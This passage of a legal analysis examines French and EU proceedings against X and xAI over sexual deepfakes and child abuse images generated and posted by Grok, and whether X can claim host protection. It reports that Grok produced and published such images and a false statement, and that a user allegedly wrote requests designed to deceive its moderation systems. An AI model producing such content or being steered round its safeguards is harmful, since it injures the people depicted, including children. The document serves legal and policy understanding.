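By early December, no decision by the investigating judges had become public, including any summons, formal investigation or warrant for the five suspects. Judges took only four days to decide in Durov's case, but he was in custody, so they had to act quickly. They do not have to move as fast when suspects are at home abroad.

Judicial investigations are secret, so the gendarmes may well be questioning witnesses or studying seized computers for the judges without any public report of it. If Musk had been placed under formal investigation, the news would probably have got out, since his lawyers would know and X readily publicizes its grievances. The lack of news about an arrest warrant is weaker evidence that none exists, because judges may keep a warrant quiet in the hope that the suspect will travel. Brousse's call for formal investigation suggests only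 that the judges had not taken that step when she finished writing.

In the summer, Godard (2026) relayed press claims in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, an article on a site about Apple products. According to these claims, unnamed magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences, which could eventually lead to a ban on the network in France. This was not a decision, and the idea may not have come from the judges in this case, because the French word *magistrats* covers prosecutors as well as judges.

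X's lawyer, Kami Haeri, did not immediately respond to Reuters when the prosecutors announced their application, and neither X nor SpaceX immediately responded to Arab News. No application by X to annul evidence or end the investigation has become public. The companies have few ways to file one until the judges give them a status in the case, although X's French subsidiary can still challenge the February search separately.

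The judges can send the United States their own request for evidence. The judges' independence is harder to dispute, but the request would go through the same French ministry to the same American department, and their involvement does not remove that department's objections to the case.

The application of 6 May is the last step that the French authorities have confirmed. The latest confirmed development in the proceedings is that e-Enfance joined as a civil party, which was announced on 29 June.

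## Whether X can claim a host's protection for what Grok produces

On 7 August 2026, Godard relayed press claims that French magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences and no longer as a host. No magistrate appears to have proposed this publicly.

The proposal as reported is also confused, because magistrates do not grant host status to a company and cannot withdraw it. Host status is a defence, and a court decides whether it covers particular content. If the defence fails, prosecutors still have to prove the offence. Godard wrote that the change could lead to much heavier penalties, but French law already punishes accomplices as severely as the people they help, so the change would mainly affect what prosecutors have to prove.

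Treating X as co-author of everything its users post would also contradict the French government. In its December 2024 circular to prosecutors and judges, the Ministère de la Justice named X as an example of an online platform, which it defined as a hosting service that stores information and distributes it to the public at a user's request. It is much more plausible to treat X as co-author only of what Grok posts.

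### Could France block X?

There is no sign that France was about to block X over Grok. Godard called blocking a theoretical possibility, and a French court could order it without first reclassifying X. Article 6-3 of the 2004 law on the digital economy lets a judge order measures to prevent or stop harm caused by online content, and the order can apply to anyone able to help. The State relied on this article in 2025 to request provisional blocks on the streaming site Kick and the retailer Shein. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) announced both decisions on 19 December. It refused to suspend Shein, which had withdrawn the illegal products, because that would have been disproportionate. X could make a similar argument, since it restricted Grok's account in January and most posts on the network are legal.

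Courts block a site more readily when the whole site serves an illegal purpose. In September 2026, at the request of the regulator Arcom, the Paris court ordered Bouygues Telecom, Free, Orange and SFR to block a French-language paedophile forum (Rees, 2026, *Legarçon.net : la justice ordonne le blocage du forum pédophile « La Garçonnière »*).

The Digital Services Act allows a temporary block too, but only as a last resort. The infringement must persist, cause serious harm and involve a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. For X, the Irish regulator would have to ask an Irish court for the order, so French magistrates could not use this route themselves.

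That autumn, for reasons unrelated to Grok, the French prime minister's office considered cutting off TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Two days later, on 26 October, the government proposed an amendment in the Sénat that would require platforms, including X, to remove calls to insurrection within an hour or risk being blocked (Lausson, 2026, *Un amendement au Sénat obligerait TikTok, Instagram et X à retirer*).

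### The conditions of the host's protection

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act exempts a host from criminal as well as civil liability for information that a user provides and asks it to store. The exemption applies only if the host has no actual knowledge of the illegal content or, once it has that knowledge, acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it. Another article forbids member states from making hosts monitor everything they store.

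The EU carried this rule over from a 2000 directive, so the Court of Justice's older judgments still matter. In *Google France* (2010), the court considered advertisements that appeared when people searched for a brand name. It held that Google could be a host if its role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, with no knowledge of the advertisements or control over them. Charging for the service did not disqualify Google, but national courts could take into account any part it had played in writing the advertisement.

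A year later, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, the court held that eBay had an active role, and so no protection, when it promoted sellers' offers or helped improve their presentation. The preamble to the Digital Services Act follows the same approach and adds that the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself.

### A user uploads an illegal image

If a user posts a child abuse image on X, the company stores it at his request and is a host in the ordinary sense. It is not liable for the image while nobody there knows about it. A report from a child-protection association that identifies the post would normally give X that knowledge, because a moderator can see at once that such an image is illegal. A sexual deepfake of an adult can be harder to judge, since the picture does not show whether the woman consented. If she reported that she had not, X's claim to a host's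 protection would be much weaker.

French law also gives a host 24 hours to remove a child abuse image once the police cybercrime office asks it to. Failing to comply carries up to a year in prison and a €250,000 fine, according to the Ministère de la Justice, and for habitual failures the fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The prosecutors have not included this offence in their published lists, which suggests that their suspicions about child abuse images do not rest on missed deadlines.

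A host that looks for less illegal content will know about less of it, so if X weakened its detection tools in 2025, it may have reduced its own exposure as a host under the knowledge condition. But X could not claim that better detection would have endangered its protection, because under article 7 of the Act, voluntary searches carried out in good faith do not end the exemption.

The host's protection may make little difference to the suspected complicity in distributing these images, because prosecutors must prove in any case that a manager knowingly helped a user. Proof of that would also make it very hard for X to argue that it was a neutral host. If prosecutors can show only that managers knew abuse images existed somewhere on the network, both the complicity case and the challenge to X's host status look weak.

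In December 2025 the Court of Justice limited the protection in another way. In *Russmedia*, a user of a Romanian website had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that the site's operator was responsible for handling her personal data. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person concerned or had her consent. The operator could not use the host's exemption to avoid these duties.

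The *Russmedia* ruling could matter for the personal-data offences that prosecutors added in May 2026. A sexual picture of a real woman raises similar concerns whether a user uploads it or Grok makes it. But the case concerned classified advertisements, and a network that had to check every post this way would struggle to operate. Prosecutors would also still have to prove a criminal offence.

### X's recommendation algorithm promotes the image

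Suppose X's software then shows the man's image to 50,000 people because it predicts they will look at it. X probably keeps the protection under current EU case law, although showing the image so widely makes the harm much worse and makes it harder to call X passive. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that YouTube's automatic indexing, search function and recommendations based on users' preferences did not show that it knew about particular illegal uploads.

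The structure of the Digital Services Act also favours X. The Act defines an online platform as a type of host and requires platforms to explain their recommendation algorithms. It would make little sense for using such an algorithm to be enough to end host status.

Etienne Wery, a lawyer, asks whether networks designed to hold visitors' attention can still claim to be hosts (Wery, 2026, *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?*). In *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l'hébergeur*, Wery (2026) says the case law is becoming stricter towards platforms. In January 2026, for example, the Cour de cassation refused to treat Airbnb as a mere host. Airbnb imposed rules on landlords and guests throughout the transaction and promoted some listings by giving their landlords a special status. X also promotes some accounts, but it does not supervise a transaction between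 users who post images and those who see them.

Deliberate intervention would differ from automatic ranking. If a manager told engineers to boost a particular account, X would have chosen that account's posts and could not easily claim a neutral role. Éric Bothorel's original complaint about Musk's "personal interventions" made a similar accusation. But the host's protection concerns liability for illegal content, and the political posts in that complaint were mostly legal. Nor would the protection settle whether X tampered with a data processing system, because that accusation concerns X's own conduct.

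### Grok makes the image and posts it

Now suppose that the man, as in the wedding photograph example, supplies only a sentence asking Grok for a sexual picture, which Grok's account then posts.

Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provides, and it is hard to say that the man provided a picture that did not exist when he made his request. Under *Google France*, helping to write an advertisement can count against a host, so making the whole picture should count against it much more.

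X Corp's best argument is probably that xAI is a separate company that uses X like any other account holder, and that X Corp merely hosts its posts. The Act removes the protection when a user acts under the host's authority or control, but X Corp does not obviously control xAI. The two companies belong to the same group, and Musk controls both.

This defence relies heavily on the separation between two companies that both present Grok as a feature of X. When the European Commission opened its investigation, it described Grok as developed "by the provider of X", in text reproduced by IT-Online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the legal and technical links between the two companies and finds that Grok, which exists in three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it. That conclusion concerns X's duty to assess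 risks, so it does not settle who published a particular picture, but it makes it harder for X to treat Grok as an ordinary customer.

A German court has treated one of Grok's posts as xAI's own statement. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI, not X Corp, after Grok falsely wrote on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The order was civil and concerned a false statement, but it supports the view that a company answers for what its own account posts.

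The result could change if the man made the picture in the private version of Grok and uploaded it from his own account. X Corp could then claim a host's protection for that post. xAI would still have made the picture, but the man would have looked at it and decided to publish it.

X would probably lose the protection for many of Grok's public posts even if a court accepted that X Corp hosted them. Once somebody had reported a clearly illegal picture, X had to remove it quickly, and any delay would count against X whether it was the publisher or only the host. The distinction between publisher and host matters much more for pictures that nobody had reported.

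The difference between hosting and publishing may explain why Paris prosecutors allege complicity for the child abuse images but not for the sexual deepfakes. Losing the host's protection would not by itself make X guilty of distributing the deepfakes, because prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

### The argument that Grok is only a tool

X and xAI can argue more simply, without relying on EU case law, that responsibility lies with the user, who chooses the victim and decides how to humiliate her. Few people would blame the maker of ordinary photo-editing software for the same image, and on this view Grok only makes the editing faster. Holding xAI liable for every bad result could also lead it to refuse many harmless requests.

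xAI put this argument into practice on 14 July 2026, when it sued one of its own users for the first time. According to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026), the company filed a 12-page complaint in a federal court in Texas against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI accuses him of using Grok to generate child abuse images. It says that he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote requests designed to deceive Grok's moderation systems. He allegedly turned non-sexual photographs into explicit pictures without the consent of the people in them.

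If these allegations are true, Harwood deserves most of the blame. A company cannot foresee every way around its safeguards, and a man who hides his identity and evades them knows he is doing something forbidden. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the wave of deepfakes around the new year, when users generally had no safeguards to evade.

The lawsuit also weakens the comparison with photo-editing software. If xAI has moderation systems that a user must deceive, it has some control over what Grok produces. Safeguards should not count against a company, because companies would then have a reason to remove them. But xAI cannot easily describe Grok as a passive instrument while saying that Grok is supposed to refuse certain requests.

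Control also depends on resources. Vergnolle, citing a Washington Post report on internal documents, writes that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By one outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A small team makes it less convincing to blame users alone for failures that better-staffed safeguards might have prevented, although safeguards can be automated and a small team does not prove that managers intended any offence.

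The biggest problem with comparing Grok to photo-editing software is that Grok's account published the picture, which such software does not do. The offence consists of showing a sexual deepfake to others, so who published the picture matters more than who had the idea for it.

French courts can find both the user and the company guilty. The argument that Grok is only a tool is therefore a good reason to prosecute users, but not to rule out prosecuting anyone else. It is strongest on intent, because a manager who had put reasonable safeguards in place could say that users had bypassed them.

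EU law has begun to regulate the makers of AI nudification tools directly. A ban on these tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, too late to cover the pictures in the French case. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

### What the European Commission is investigating

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, eight days before the search in Paris. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU. The Commission also widened the investigation it had opened in December 2023 to look further at the risks of X's recommendation algorithm.

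The Commission's Grok investigation concerns articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. These articles require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, act against those risks and report on what they have done. X could therefore be in breach if it failed to think seriously about the danger before launching the function. The Commission doesn't need to show that a particular picture was illegal or that Musk knew about it.

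| | French criminal case | Commission's Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did particular people or companies commit offences? | Did X properly assess and reduce Grok's risks? |
| Possible targets | X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings Corp, Musk and Yaccarino | The provider of X |
| Powers | Searches, seizures, interviews and arrest warrants | Demands for information, inspections, interim measures and binding commitments |
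| State of mind | Intent, for the main suspected offences | Intent or negligence, for a fine |
| Highest penalty | Ten years in prison for individuals, and €5 million for a company for a single offence | 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover |

X's own reports offer the Commission promising initial evidence. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its distribution as a "low risk item" because X considered the risk under control. This does little to show that X assessed the risk thoroughly. In the French case, the same passage could help the defence because it suggests that managers thought their controls worked, unless internal messages show otherwise.

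Vergnolle describes child abuse images as the content whose illegality is "least in doubt" and says that Grok produced at least 23,000 of them. Vergnolle is right about the illegality of such images, but the figure is CCDH's rough extrapolation, and some of the images it counts may not meet the legal definition. The Commission can avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on X's preparations.

A Commission official said that X's January restrictions did not resolve broader concerns about Grok and that X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. X referred to its statement of 14 January, in which it promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

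By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision on Grok. Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December, and no preliminary findings on Grok appear to have become public. Such findings would set out the suspected breaches without deciding the case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The company can read the file and reply in writing, the Commission consults a board of national regulators, and only then can it adopt a decision and impose a fine. The wait over Grok is not unusual by comparison with the Meta case, where the preliminary findings, which concern fraudulent advertisements, came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its investigation.

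Two other Commission decisions about X are easy to confuse with the Grok case. The €120 million fine of December 2025 concerned deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers. Noude wrongly described it as a fine for failing to fight disinformation and hate speech. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably addressed the breaches behind the fine, and its approval did not clear X over Grok.

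### Can the French case conflict with EU supervision?

When the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their power to enforce the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breaches, as IT-Online reported. For example, Arcom could not run a parallel case on whether X assessed Grok's risks. The Paris judges are investigating offences under French criminal law, so the Commission's proceedings do not stop them.

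The separation is less clear for the suspected offence of running an illicit platform, because that offence requires X to have breached duties, several of which come from the Digital Services Act. One is the duty to provide a working procedure for reporting illegal content, and the Commission has been examining X's compliance with it since 2023. X could argue that French judges are in effect enforcing the Act. The prosecutors would answer that the breach is only one part of the offence.

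Under Article 82 of the Act, a national court cannot contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, and should avoid conflicting with one the Commission is considering. It can pause its own case if necessary. If the Commission found that X's reporting procedure complied with the Act, a French court could hardly convict X on the basis that it did not. A finding that X had managed Grok's risks badly would be useful background for French prosecutors, but it would not prove that anyone intended to publish a sexual deepfake.

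French judges must also apply the host's protection as EU law defines it. If they are unsure whether it covers Grok's posts, they can ask the Court of Justice. Asking would probably delay the case by more than a year, but it would give courts across the EU an answer.

X might also argue that a company based in Ireland should answer to Irish rules. EU law generally limits the restrictions that one member state can impose on online services established in another. However, on 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice allowed France, under certain conditions, to require age checks on pornographic sites based abroad (Lausson, 2026, *Pornhub, Xvideos, xHamster : la justice valide la méthode de la France*). The judgment makes it harder to claim that only the home country's rules matter. The argument would also fit X's Irish company better than the companies on the French prosecutors' list, X Corp and xAI,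 which are American.

Double punishment is a more serious possibility if both cases succeed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence, and a very large administrative fine can count as a criminal penalty for this purpose. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings over the same facts if the law made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated their work and the combined penalties were proportionate. X Corp could argue that it was being punished twice if the Commission fined it over the same conduct, but a fine imposed only on the company would not protect Musk from a personal conviction.
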